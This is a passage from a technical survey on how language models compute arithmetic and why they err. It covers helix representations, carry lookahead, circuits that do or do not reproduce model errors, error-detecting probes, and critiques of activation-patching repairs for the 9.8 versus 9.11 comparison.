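Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark, so the choice of models can't explain why their accounts differ. The two accounts mostly describe the same system at different levels. The helix describes the model's vectors, and the heuristics describe the neurons that read them. A neuron that reads the period-10 circle can respond to results ending in 8, while one that reads the period-100 circle and the linear coordinate can respond to results from 150 to 180.

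Kantamneni and Tegmark's neuron experiment supports this reading. They replaced the input to each of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons with a sum of waves of the four periods plus a linear part. With all other neurons fixed at their averages, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The two paths in Claude also fit this reading, with the short periods giving the last digit, and the longest period together with the linear coordinate giving the rough size. Levy and Geva's circular digit probes also use a period of 10.

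Researchers still disagree about whether the model first computes the sum and then reads out the answer. In the Clock account it does, whereas in the heuristic account neurons can favour particular answers directly based on the two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. The evidence for an intermediate sum is good in GPT-J but weaker in Llama. At some layers of GPT-J, a nine-coordinate helix for the sum matched the effect of the real vector better than a 27-dimensional summary did.

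If a model stores the sum in one place, a correction there could fix many wrong answers at once, but if thousands of neurons each contribute directly to the answer, a repair would probably have to retrain many of them. One way to find out would be to take an addition problem that the model gets wrong and patch in the helix for the correct result. If the answer is still wrong, the fault is in the readout. Kantamneni and Tegmark patched only problems that the model gets right, so their experiments don't answer this question.

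### Carries from further right

In these studies, the answer is a single token or is short enough for the model to compute all at once. A model that writes one digit at a time also has to compute carries in advance, and when it fails to, it makes the close-carry errors that Bie and colleagues counted.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. If the digits in the next column add up to *t*, the carry from that column is

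carry = ⌊(*t* + *c*) / 10⌋

where *c* is the carry coming in from further right and the brackets mean rounding down. The proposed heuristic works out the result for the smallest and largest possible *c*, and guesses if they differ. With two numbers, *c* is 0 or 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the carry is 1 either way and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry is 0 or 1 and the first digit could be 3 or 4.

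Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both write single digits. At the moment when the models were about to write the hundreds digit, probes could recover the units digit less than 24% of the time, and the tens digit considerably more often. The group also constructed sets of 100 sums for different kinds of carry. Both models got the first digit right at least 99% of the time when the tens digits did not add up to 9, and made many more mistakes when they did:

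| Tens digits add up to 9 | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Without a carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The heuristic predicts that these sums are hard, but the models do better than the 50% that guessing would give. They must therefore have some information about the units, even if it is unreliable.

The problem should get worse when adding more numbers, because the incoming carry can take more values. Baeumel and colleagues predict that the heuristic gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time for two numbers and 87.8% for four. They treated every possible column total as equally likely, but 9 is the most common total of two random digits and occurs 10% of the time. Allowing for this lowers the predictions to 95% for two numbers and about 85% for four. The table compares both sets of predictions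 with the models' first-digit accuracy when given one solved example.

| Numbers added | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | about 90% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 87.8% | about 85% | 90.7% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | about 80% | 83.9% | 70.8% |

The heuristic predicts the decline fairly well, but it isn't an upper limit, since Gemma does better than either prediction in every row. It also can't explain all the errors. With four numbers, Gemma got the units digit right only 72.8% of the time and Mistral 65.7%. No carry enters the units column, so looking further ahead would not fix those mistakes.

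Llama-3-8B writes three digits per token, and it made no mistakes on the three-digit sums where the tens digits add up to 9. Its errors appeared in six-digit sums, which take two tokens. It was less accurate on the last digit of the first token when the carry had started two columns to the right, as in 111,382 + 111,634. Singh and Strouse found most of GPT-3.5's off-by-one errors in the same place. So carry errors still occur with longer tokens, but at the boundary between tokens.

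One repair is to have the model write the units digit first, so that each carry is available when it is needed. Another, which Baeumel and colleagues suggest but did not test, is to train on sums that require looking further ahead. Both ideas follow from the pattern of wrong answers, so researchers could have proposed them without looking inside the model.

### Why multiplication is harder to learn

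Writing the units first is not enough for multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small models from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order. After ordinary training on 80,800 examples, a model with two layers and four attention heads per layer got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products.

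The difficulty lies in how many digits each part of the answer depends on. If *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units digits, *a*₁ and *b*₁ the tens, and so on, the running sum for column *k* is

*S*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ (for all *i* + *j* = *k*) + ⌊*S*ₖ₋₁ / 10⌋

The digit to write is the remainder when *S*ₖ is divided by 10. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4, so the answer is 408. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the units digit depends on one pair of digits, but the fourth digit from the right depends on ten pairs.

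The model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest. A model with 12 layers failed in the same way. But Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion weights that reached 95%, and GPT-5.5 gets nearly all such products right, so the small models' failure is not a general limit on transformers.

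The same two-layer model reached 100% when Bai and colleagues trained it with implicit chain of thought. This method starts with examples that include the written steps and removes a few more at each stage of training, until only the question and answer remain. In the trained model, heads in the first layer each attend to a pair of digits and store information about the pair at an earlier position. Heads in the second layer then retrieve the pairs needed for the digit the model is about to write. Probes could read the running sum much more accurately from this model than from the one that failed.

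Bai and colleagues then tried to teach multiplication without any written steps. They added a second term to the training loss:

*L* = *L*(answer) + λ × *L*(running sum)

The new term is the error of small linear probes that predict *S*ₖ from the outputs of two second-layer heads, and λ sets its weight. With this term, the two-layer model got 99% of products right.

This is one of the clearest cases of an explanation leading to a fix, but the circuit's contribution is uncertain. The running sum comes from the arithmetic of long multiplication, so someone could have chosen it as a training target without inspecting a model. Implicit chain of thought also did slightly better by supplying the steps directly. As with the probe loss for comparisons, the experiment had no control that trained the same heads to predict something else. The models were also small and learned only one task, so the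 results don't show that the extra loss would repair a language model that has other abilities to preserve.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes this diagnosis, arguing that distant digits matter only because models receive the numbers as a single line of text and process them in a fixed number of layers. Wei's alternative is a grid in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the product of two binary digits, *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ. Each step involves only neighbouring cells: products move diagonally towards the first column, where those with the same place value add up, and any carry moves down to the next cell.

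A network with 321 weights learned this rule from numbers two to six binary digits long. It then multiplied numbers up to 4,096 binary digits long without error, although Wei tested only 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths. Five other networks, including transformers, learned the individual steps perfectly but failed when repeating them on larger grids.

The grid already contains every product of two digits, the training data includes the correct result of each step, and the network takes more steps for longer numbers. A language model answering in one pass has none of these advantages. Wei's result therefore supports giving a model more steps and a better layout, either in its written working or in a separate component, rather than correcting the circuit it already has.

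## Whether known circuits account for wrong answers

Researchers usually find and test circuits on prompts that the model answers correctly, so a circuit may not reproduce the model's errors. Suppose that on a prompt for the larger of 9.8 and 9.11, the full model outputs 9.11 but the circuit alone outputs 9.8. The circuit's comparison then works, and something outside the circuit causes the error. Retraining the circuit's heads would change parts that already work.

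Strengthening such a circuit's output might still help, because it could outweigh the interference. But without knowing where the interference comes from, researchers can't predict how much to strengthen the output for a given prompt or which correct answers the change would make wrong.

### Measuring agreement on errors

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested how often published and automatically discovered circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. They gave the full model and the circuit the same prompt and the same list of candidate answers, and took the candidate with the highest logit as the choice of each. They then calculated two scores:

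- **Correct agreement** is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives.
- **Error agreement** is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly.

If a model outputs 148 for 226 − 68, a circuit that outputs the correct result, 158, does not match the model's answer. Neither does a circuit that makes a different mistake and outputs 168.

A circuit can score almost perfectly on the usual faithfulness measure and still reproduce none of the model's errors. Suppose a model favours the right answer by 3 logits on 99 prompts and the wrong answer by 0.5 on one more, so its average margin is 2.965. A circuit that matches the model on the 99 prompts but favours the right answer by 0.5 on the last one has an average margin of 2.975. Its faithfulness is almost perfect because the two averages are so close, but its error agreement is 0% because it correctly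 answers the only prompt the model gets wrong.

### Errors in identifying a name

The most detailed results come from a task without numbers. GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with the correct name, in this case Sara. It chose the wrong one of the two names in 884 of 100,000 such sentences.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested a 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand in 2023, along with circuits from three automated methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. The table shows the results when everything outside the circuit is replaced with its average activation. The last two columns include only errors and correct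 answers whose margins are similar.

| Circuit | Size | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Correct agreement, matched margins | Error agreement, matched margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

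The circuit found by hand has a faithfulness of 0.956, yet it gives the right name for about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong.

Models tend to make errors when the margin between their top two candidates is small, and a small difference between the circuit and the model can then reverse the choice. To control for this, the group paired each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's margin. This kept 805 of the 884 errors. The gap for the EAP-IG circuit shrank from 57 to 40 percentage points, so small margins explain part of it, but the gap for the circuit found by hand barely changed.

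Matching errors with correct answers of similar margin made more difference on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers on the harder ARC questions and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers with margins like those of the errors. The circuit was therefore unreliable when the margin was small, whether the model was right or wrong.

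The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. The automated methods are all designed to match the model's whole output, including its mistakes, but the model was wrong on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the name circuits. Giving errors half the weight in ACDC raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the harder ARC questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the prompts used for discovery, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and only 54.4% of errors.

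The scores also depend on the type of ablation. When the group replaced the ablated parts with activations from another sentence instead of averages, the circuit found by hand reproduced 40.6% of errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. Circuits usually reproduced correct answers more often than errors, but on a task about completing Python documentation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

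### Restoring the missing heads

To find out what the manually identified circuit was missing, Zhang, Geng and colleagues searched for attention heads that would make it reproduce more errors. They added 63 of the 3,574 combinations of head and token position they considered. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model answered incorrectly, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

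Two controls make this result more convincing. Adding random heads to the circuit in a similar structure gave an error agreement of 17% to 41%, so the choice of heads mattered. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, until its correct agreement matched the enlarged circuit's, gave an error agreement of only 20.4%. However, on another 5,200 prompts the enlarged circuit lost 0.85 percentage points of correct agreement, more than the 0.5 points the search was meant to allow.

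The group then traced how the added heads cause the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original circuit contains "inhibition" heads, which detect the repeated name and steer later heads away from copying it. Some of the added heads supply information about the object, such as the bone, which changes the inhibition heads' output. Later heads then copy Courtney instead of Sara. Feeding the changed inhibition signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

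Replacing the information about the object with information from the word "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When the group repeated this with the inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so the object affects the answer largely through those heads. This agrees with *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which had found that the same circuit matches GPT-2 worst on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. Early heads also alter the vector for the correct name, and this separate effect alone was enough to reproduce 35 of the errors.

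On the 26,000 prompts, running the original circuit by itself would correct 193 of GPT-2's 225 errors but introduce about 170 new ones, so even a correct circuit doesn't necessarily provide a repair. The link between the object and the inhibition heads is a more specific target, but the tracing covered only prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong. It doesn't show how blocking that link would affect the prompts GPT-2 gets right.

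### Too few numeric errors to test

Zhang, Geng and colleagues studied only one numeric task, subtraction in Llama-3.1 8B. The model chose among the whole numbers from 0 to 99 and got 944 of 1,000 test questions right. The team built circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, and plotted agreement at each size without stating the percentages.

Those curves can't be very precise because they rest on only 56 errors. Each error changes error agreement by 1.8 percentage points, and a measured value of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%. Only 20 errors remained after matching margins, so the test can't reliably distinguish a failure to explain errors from a general weakness on cases with small margins.

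For subtraction, the average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes was 0.0036, the smallest for any of the six combinations of model and task in this part of the study. But this average weights each size range by its width, so circuits with up to 1% of the connections get less than 1% of the weight. If their faithfulness were off by 0.4 on average, they would add only about 0.0036 to the score. The result is therefore weak evidence about the small circuits that would be most useful for choosing what to repair.

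The group left out addition because the model made only seven errors on the test set. If a circuit reproduced four of them, its true error agreement could be from about 18% to 90%. They couldn't test subtraction in Gemma-2 or Qwen-2.5 because their tokenizers split the answers into digits. They also left out the greater-than task, on which Hanna and colleagues had reported no errors by GPT-2. Researchers could still measure error agreement on the "ended … started" sentences, which GPT-2 does get wrong.

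The gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors is well established for names but not for arithmetic. The nearest evidence for arithmetic is the small comparison by Nikankin and colleagues, in which heuristic neurons supported the correct answer slightly less when Llama 3 8B was wrong.

### Computing a sum without checking it

Researchers can also use a circuit to predict errors that they have not yet tested. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small models judge worked solutions to simple addition problems. In a typical solution, Jane has 5 + 8 = 13 apples, so she has 13 apples in total. The model has to judge whether the reasoning is valid. The researchers changed the result of the sum, the final answer or both to another number from 10 to 19.

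A model scored a point only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct version, so a model that accepted everything would score 0%. The table gives average accuracy over eight wordings of the problem.

| Model | Only the sum is wrong (5 + 8 = 16, so 13) | Only the answer is wrong (5 + 8 = 13, so 16) | Both are wrong (5 + 8 = 16, so 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
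| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models always gave the right result when they had to complete the same sums themselves. They could add 5 and 8, but mostly failed to notice that 16 was wrong when the solution repeated it.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found the reason in the circuits that detect the first two kinds of error. These circuits rely heavily on "consistency heads", which compare the digits in the sum with those in the final answer. A model that checks only whether the two numbers match should accept a wrong number that appears twice, and the models did accept it. The group had found the circuits using only prompts that the models judged correctly, so in this case circuits identified from correct judgments helped to explain incorrect ones.

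The group also took the attention patterns of six consistency heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B from a solution with one wrong number, amplified them about threefold, and inserted them when the model processed solutions where both numbers were wrong. Qwen then detected many more of the errors, while changing six random heads did not have the same effect. This confirms that the consistency heads affect error detection, but it isn't a repair, because the inserted patterns came from solutions where the two numbers already didn't match.

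A second intervention tried to give the early layers information they lacked. Probes could read the correct sum reliably only in the later layers, after the consistency heads had run. At the digit 1 in "5 + 8 = 16", Qwen's late layers encode the digit it would write next, 3. The group took the layer 22 vector at that position and added it to layer 1 at the following digit, 6, so that the early layers could compare the written digit with the computed one.

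This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the repeated errors by around 81%. The paper apparently means percentage points, since it describes the gap as effectively closed. Accuracy on solutions where only the sum was wrong did not fall much. The gain was smaller in Llama-3.2-3B, for which the group used different layers.

The explanation did guide this change, since it identified what information was missing and where it was needed. But the change improves how a model checks a sum, not how it calculates one, and the experiment covered only pairs of single-digit numbers. The group also didn't report a control that added an unrelated late-layer vector, which would have shown whether the improvement depended on the correct sum.

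### Detecting wrong sums with probes

Researchers can also try to detect an error without explaining it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied Gemma 2 2B on three-digit sums with totals below 1,000. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong (1.04%), and all but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit. They therefore trained probes on the vector at the equals sign to predict both the hundreds digit the model was about to write and the correct one.

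In the late layers, both kinds of probe were more than 90% accurate on a set that mixed right and wrong answers. Detectors that predicted whether the model's digit was wrong were also more than 90% accurate, and some approached 95%. At first sight, this suggests that the model represents the right answer internally even when it outputs a wrong one.

A probe might add the numbers itself rather than read the model's answer. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the correct total did not work well until much later layers, which suggests that these probes depend on the model's own calculation. The test isn't conclusive, because a probe with about 560 training examples may be unable to learn addition even from perfectly readable digits. The researchers conclude only that the late layers contain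 partial, noisy information about the right answer.

The detectors' accuracy was also measured on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Among 10,000 ordinary sums, Gemma would get about 104 wrong. A detector that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would flag 99 of those errors, along with about 495 correct answers, so only one flag in six would mark an actual error.

The group then used a detector to trigger a second attempt. They had Gemma solve addition-only word problems from GSM8K, writing each step as an equation. A detector trained only on plain sums was about 85% accurate on these steps, compared with 72% for the best detector when Gemma wrote its working freely. When the detector flagged a step, the system added a short message marking it as suspicious, and Gemma calculated it again.

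Out of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 correct ones. With the best prompt wording, Gemma corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and kept all 22 correct answers. Telling the model that it was definitely wrong worked less well: it corrected 16 errors and made one correct answer wrong. The group didn't compare this method with asking Gemma to repeat randomly chosen steps, so it's hard to tell how much the detector helped beyond giving Gemma another attempt.

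Detecting that an answer is wrong doesn't identify which part of the calculation to change. In an example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B used 30 instead of 7 for the number of days in a week. A probe gave the working a score of 0.932 for being wrong, while the model rated its own confidence at five out of five. The probe's score doesn't identify the 30 as the mistake. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which steering two models along the direction of a correctness probe did not consistently raise accuracy.

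### What an explanation of an error has to show

To guide a repair, an explanation should reproduce the model's particular mistakes on new inputs. When the question is whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, matching the model's wrong answers isn't enough, because a circuit that always chose 9.11 would match all of them. The proposed circuit should also choose 9.8 in the prompt format where Llama-3.1-8B does, and when the number is written as 9.80.

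The explanation should also say which inputs will fail, as the consistency heads did. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a similar prediction for carries, based on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B. They propose that the model keeps a continuous estimate of the carry into each column:

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ is the total for the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. If Φ were 1.01 and the model's estimate were too low by 0.02, rounding down would give 0 instead of 1.

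This predicts that errors will be concentrated where Φ is close to a whole number, as Wen and colleagues observed. But the limited lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues propose would also cause errors in many of the same sums. Correcting errors caused by noise would require a more precise estimate, while correcting those caused by limited lookahead would require information from further right. Wen and colleagues report that comparing the written digit with the decoded column total and carry can detect and correct errors, whether noise or limited lookahead caused them.

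Separating such explanations requires an intervention. Removing the proposed cause should correct wrong answers, as replacing the object did for most of the 137 name errors, without changing correct ones. Boosting a helpful component is weaker evidence. In an arithmetic problem from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a model subtracted at the wrong point, and amplifying a multiplication feature corrected the error. This shows that the feature can change the answer, but the original error could have come from a weak multiplication signal or from something else that favoured subtraction.

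## Correcting answers by changing activations

Researchers can test an explanation of an error by changing a model's activations while it runs. If the change reliably corrects the answer, it might also serve as a repair. In the most direct attempt on the decimal question, Sandoval changed activations at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials. However, those trials repeated a single question, and the paper's explanations of how the correction works contradict each other.

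### Three ways to ask the same question

Sandoval asked the model "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. The question-and-answer format puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" on a new line after it. The chat format puts Llama's conversation markers around the question, and the plain format only adds "Answer:" at the end. In 1,000 runs of each format, the model was wrong 100% of the time in the question-and-answer format, 95% in the chat format and 0% in the plain format.

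The 95% error rate is odd because Sandoval set the temperature to 0. The model therefore always picked the top token, and repeating a prompt should give the same answer every time. The error rate for any one prompt should be 0% or 100%, and the paper's introduction puts the chat format at 100%. A comparison of six models includes error rates such as 5% and 95% from ten runs per model, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. One appendix also contradicts the main text by listing the question-and-answer prompt as the one that works. This is probably a slip, because the replication templates match the main text.

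Sandoval first suspected that the format tokens were drawing attention away from the numbers. At layer 10, the format tokens received 75.6% of the attention in the failing formats and 59.4% in the working one. Varying this share between 40% and 60% didn't change the answer, so Sandoval concluded that the difference was a symptom of the error, not its cause.

### Copying attention from the correct run

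The correction copies activations from the plain run into the failing question-and-answer run. Sandoval began near layer 25, where 9 was the top token in the plain run but the failing run gave "both" a probability of 36.5%. Copying the whole output of layers in this region produced gibberish, mostly repeated punctuation and fragments of code. A whole-layer copy replaces all the information stored at a position, including information about the surrounding text, so the later layers probably received vectors that didn't fit the rest of the prompt.

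Sandoval then copied only the output of the attention heads and let the MLP in the same layer process it. The model answered correctly only when the output was copied at layer 10. Copying at layers 6 to 9 gave wrong or ambiguous answers, and copying at layers 11 to 28 gave wrong ones. Copying only the MLP output at layer 10 had no effect. In the opposite direction, copying the layer 10 attention output from the failing run into the plain run produced the error. These results come from a single question.

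It is less clear what the copy transfers, because some passages describe copying the heads' outputs and others describe replacing their attention weights. The weights only determine how much each head draws from each position, so replacing them would leave the failing run's information about the numbers in place. Copying the outputs would also bring in information from the correct run, possibly including the result of the comparison.

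Another problem is that the copying procedure matches positions by their place in the prompt, up to the length of the shorter prompt. The question-and-answer prompt starts with two extra tokens, "Q" and ":", so every later token is shifted by two places. The output computed for the 8 in 9.8 would therefore be copied onto the 9 before it, and the last positions of the longer prompt, where the model starts to write its answer, would receive nothing. If the code follows this rule, the failing run doesn't simply receive a correct reading of each number.

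Copying attention from other questions would help show what the copy transfers. In the plain format, the model also correctly answers "3.4 or 3.25", where the first number is larger, and "7.85 or 7.9", where the second is larger. If attention copied from each of these runs separately made the model choose 9.8 over 9.11, the copy would be changing how the model responds to the format. If only the first run worked, the copy might be carrying a result such as "the first number is larger".

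### One question, repeated 1,000 times

Sandoval gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the success rate. That interval would be appropriate for 1,000 different questions, but the 1,000 runs were identical and had no randomness, so they amount to one observation. Repeating the run confirms that the program gives the same output each time, but it doesn't measure how often the correction would work on other numbers.

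The only evidence on that comes from five pairs:

| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | Result of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Corrected |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Nothing to correct |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Nothing to correct |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Nothing to correct |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Not corrected |

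The model made the error on two of the five pairs, and the copy corrected one of them. The paper nevertheless states that the correction works whenever the error occurs, and it reports success on 80% of the pairs. That figure seems to count the three pairs that needed no correction as successes.

Sandoval suggests that 10.9 and 10.11 failed because of tokenization, but Llama 3.1 splits both 10.11 and 9.11 into three tokens. The model got 8.7 and 8.12 right in both formats, although that pair has the same form as 9.8 and 9.11. The error may therefore depend on the particular numbers, which would fit interference from dates or Bible verses, but one pair is far too little evidence to establish this.

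Even for 9.8 and 9.11, the method isn't a usable repair, because it needs activations from a run that is already correct. Applying it to a new question would require first asking that question in the plain format, which would already give the right answer. Changing the prompt therefore corrects the answer without any change to the activations.

In Sandoval's paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that had to be replaced before the answer changed. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a summary from Sandoval's university, claims a 60% improvement in accuracy, which the paper does not report. The summary also claims no effect on overall performance, but the paper includes no test of the model's other abilities.

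### Even and odd heads

The paper claims that even-numbered heads compare numbers and odd-numbered heads do other work. Layer 10 has 16 even heads and 16 odd ones. Sandoval reports that copying any eight of the even heads always corrects the answer, that copying seven or fewer never does, and that no combination of odd heads works.

These statements conflict with other parts of the paper. According to the introduction, all 32 heads are necessary and no smaller set achieves even partial success. In one figure, copying any even head alone corrects the answer 100% of the time, but a table gives 0% for a single head.

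The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent. According to the methods, Sandoval tested every combination of 1 to 16 heads within each group, with 50 trials per combination, which makes 131,070 combinations and about 6.6 million trials. Elsewhere the paper gives a total of more than 3,000 trials and a running time of four to five hours, so Sandoval can't have run all the tests described in the methods.

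Sandoval explains the threshold of eight with five sparse-autoencoder features. In this account, each even head contributes to two or three features, so any eight heads activate all five but seven guarantee only four. As stated, this can't produce the threshold. If any eight heads activate a given feature, at most seven of the 16 even heads don't contribute to it, so a set of seven misses the feature only if it consists of exactly those heads. With five features, at most five sets of seven could fail, but Sandoval claims that all 11,440 do. A threshold on the features' combined strength would avoid this problem, but that is a different explanation.

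The evidence from features has other gaps. Of the 20 most active features, 16 were the same in both formats at layer 10, compared with two at layer 7. Sandoval uses this overlap to explain why layer 10 is the right place to intervene, but layer 31 has the same overlap. Two features labelled as detectors of the question format were 1.5 to 1.6 times as active in the failing run. Sandoval reports this difference at layer 10 in the main text but at layer 13 in an appendix. Sandoval also acknowledges that the labels are based on when the features are active, not on interventions.

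The architecture doesn't distinguish even from odd heads, because a layer adds up its heads' outputs and their order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping heads 4 and 5 along with their weights would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but give a supposed comparison head an odd number. If 16 of the 32 heads were suited to the task and their numbers were random, the chance that they would be exactly the even ones would be about one in 600 million. A mistake in how the code selects heads is a more plausible cause. The wider claim that transformers organise their heads this way also conflicts with Bhardia and colleagues' finding that the two main comparison heads in Qwen2.5-3B are numbers 5 and 7.

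Sandoval posted the paper in August 2025 with a link to the code. Another group could resolve much of the confusion with only 16 runs by checking whether a single even head is enough. They would have to start from the code, because the paper's links to precomputed activations and a demonstration still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME".

### Weakening neurons linked to Bible verses

Transluce, a research organisation, had already worked on the same question in October 2024. Its Monitor interface lets users view and steer the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. As Sandoval describes it, Monitor groups neurons by the concepts they seem to represent and flags groups that look out of place. When the model compared 9.8 and 9.11, Monitor flagged neurons linked to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Weakening these neurons reduced the error rate by 21%.

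Sandoval doesn't say whether the error rate fell by 21 percentage points or by 21%. A model that started with 45 errors in 100 questions would be left with 24 in the first case and about 36 in the second. Sandoval also doesn't give the starting error rate, the set of questions or any control, so it is hard to judge how much the labels contributed.

Weakening an equal number of neurons with unrelated labels would be the natural control. If that worked equally well, interference from Bible verses wouldn't be the explanation. The test questions should also include pairs in which the number ending in 11 is larger, such as 9.11 and 9.1, because the neurons might simply raise the logit of the token 11. And if the model no longer placed verse 9:11 after 9:8, the intervention would have replaced one error with another.

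Sandoval tried a similar approach with less success. Using a downloaded version of Monitor, Sandoval chose eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 that were more active in the chat format than in the plain one. Steering them towards their values in the correct run never corrected the answer, even at ten times the difference between the runs. Sandoval concludes that the model needs the same neurons for correct and incorrect answers, so steering could not separate the two. But most of the neurons were almost equally active in both formats; one, for example, had a value of 1.80 in the chat format and 1.68 in the plain format. Steering would also have failed if these eight neurons had little to do with the error.

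Monitor's result and this failure may be compatible, because Monitor weakened whole groups of neurons and counted errors, while Sandoval steered eight neurons on one question in a different format.

### Faults at the last layer and the first

*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a blog post about roughly 15 hours of research, examines Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model from Google that also calls 9.11 larger than 9.8. The experiments used questions of the form "Is 9.11 > 9.8?", with 500 pairs of each kind, and the model could answer only Yes or No.

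| Pairs | Accuracy when the answer is Yes | Accuracy when the answer is No |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals of different lengths | 100% | 15% |
| Decimals of equal length | 100% | 5% |
| Whole numbers of different lengths | 99% | 71% |
| Whole numbers of equal length | 99% | 74% |

Gemma answers Yes to almost every question about decimals, so it would probably agree both that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 and that 9.8 is larger than 9.11. This pattern can't come from treating the digits after the point as a whole number, because that rule gives the right answer for decimals of equal length, and Gemma did even worse on those. The same wrong answer to the standard question can evidently have different causes in different models.

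The model seems to separate the two kinds of question before it answers. Its accuracy, measured with the logit lens, reached 80–90% shortly before the last layer, layer 25, and then collapsed at that layer. Replacing the final MLP's output with the output from the previous layer improved the answers, which suggests that this MLP causes the bias.

To find the neurons responsible, the author estimated how much each one moves the margin between Yes and No:

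contribution of neuron *j* = *h*ⱼ × (*w*ⱼ · *g*)

Here *h*ⱼ is the neuron's activation, *w*ⱼ is the vector it writes into the residual stream, and *g* measures how the margin responds to a small change in that stream. A positive contribution favours Yes, so it helps when the correct answer is Yes and hurts when it is No. The study ranked all 9,216 neurons in the final MLP by their average harm and switched off the 50 most harmful.

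Accuracy rose most for whole numbers of equal length and decimals of different lengths. The trend was similar when the author picked the neurons on one set of questions and tested them on another, so the correction seems to extend to unseen numbers when the wording stays the same. The post shows the gains only in charts, so their size is hard to judge.

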